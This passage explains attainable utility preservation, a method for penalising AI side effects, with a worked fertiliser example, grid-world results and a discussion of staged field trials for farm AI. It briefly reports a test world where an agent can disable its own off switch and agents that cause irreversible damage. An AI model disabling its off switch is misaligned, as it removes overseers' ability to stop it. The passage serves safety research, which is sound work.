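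*Attainable utility preservation* tries to do this indirectly. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. The agent isn't supposed to pursue them, but it pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it *could* pursue them. Breaking a vase, for instance, makes every goal that involves an intact vase unattainable. In a simplified form, the reward for action *a* in state *s* is

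$$R(s,a)-\frac{w}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

*R* is the reward for the task, *Q_i* is the best score the agent could expect on extra goal *i* afterwards, ∅ means doing nothing, and *w* sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The choice of *w* matters a great deal. In this invented example, a program can give a field a heavy dose of fertiliser, a light dose or none:

| Dose | Task reward | Average change in the extra goals | Total, *w* = 0.1 | Total, *w* = 1 | Total, *w* = 4 |
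|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1.6 | 1.67 | **1.43** | −0.07 | −5.07 |
| Light | 1.1 | 0.33 | 1.07 | **0.77** | −0.23 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

A low weight leaves the program's choice unchanged, and a high one stops it from doing anything.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one, taking the shortest route to the goal means pushing a crate into a corner where nobody can get it out. In another, the agent can disable its own off switch. An agent trained only on the task reward did the wrong thing in three of the five worlds, while an agent using the full version of the method did the right thing in all five. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried the method in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live, die and spread by simple rules. The agent had to create or remove certain patterns without wrecking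 others. With a single random extra goal, it still completed its tasks and avoided many but not all of the side effects.

These worlds are easy in one important way, because the agent can observe everything it might damage. If a farm program has no reading for groundwater, none of its random goals can depend on groundwater, so the program isn't penalised for polluting it. A designer who knew enough to add a water sensor could often put water quality directly in the objective. The method also penalises changes in either direction, so it would penalise the program for improving the soil as well as for ruining it.

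### Trials in stages

All of these methods can fail in ways their designers didn't foresee, which is a reason to introduce a system gradually. One proposal is to test farm AI first in "digital sandboxes", closely supervised sites where a mistake would do little harm. Developers would work there with farmers, ecologists and other specialists, try to hack the machines, and share anonymised records of what went wrong. Governments could lend public land for these sites. A system that did well would then move in steps towards general use. The Hands Free Hectare project at Harper Adams University in Britain already tests autonomous farm machines in this way.

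A field trial can expose wrong predictions because the program has to deal with real crops. It can expose an omission from the objective only if somebody measures the soil and water as well as the harvest. Untreated strips provide the no-action baseline. Trials can also show how people respond to a system, which a held-out test can't. If Zillow's problem was partly that owners of bad houses accepted its offers, the company could have discovered this by making a few real offers and inspecting the houses carefully.

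The number of trial fields limits how rare a failure the trial can detect. If a program fails on each field independently with probability *r*, the chance of seeing no failures on *n* fields is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A program with a 3% failure rate has about a 5% chance of showing no failures on 100 fields, so that rate is still possible after a perfect result. Ruling out a 0.3% failure rate with the same confidence as 3% takes about 1,000 fields.

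Real failures aren't independent, because fields in the same district have the same weather. A one-year trial on a thousand fields tests the program in only one year's weather. A program that fails in one year out of ten would pass a one-year trial 90% of the time and a three-year trial 73% of the time. A small trial also can't show what happens when one program manages most of a region and a single faulty update reaches every farm on the same day.

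Slow damage is harder still to detect. If a program degrades the soil by 1% each year, the soil will be 3% worse after three years, which ordinary differences between fields could easily hide. After 30 years it will be 26% worse.
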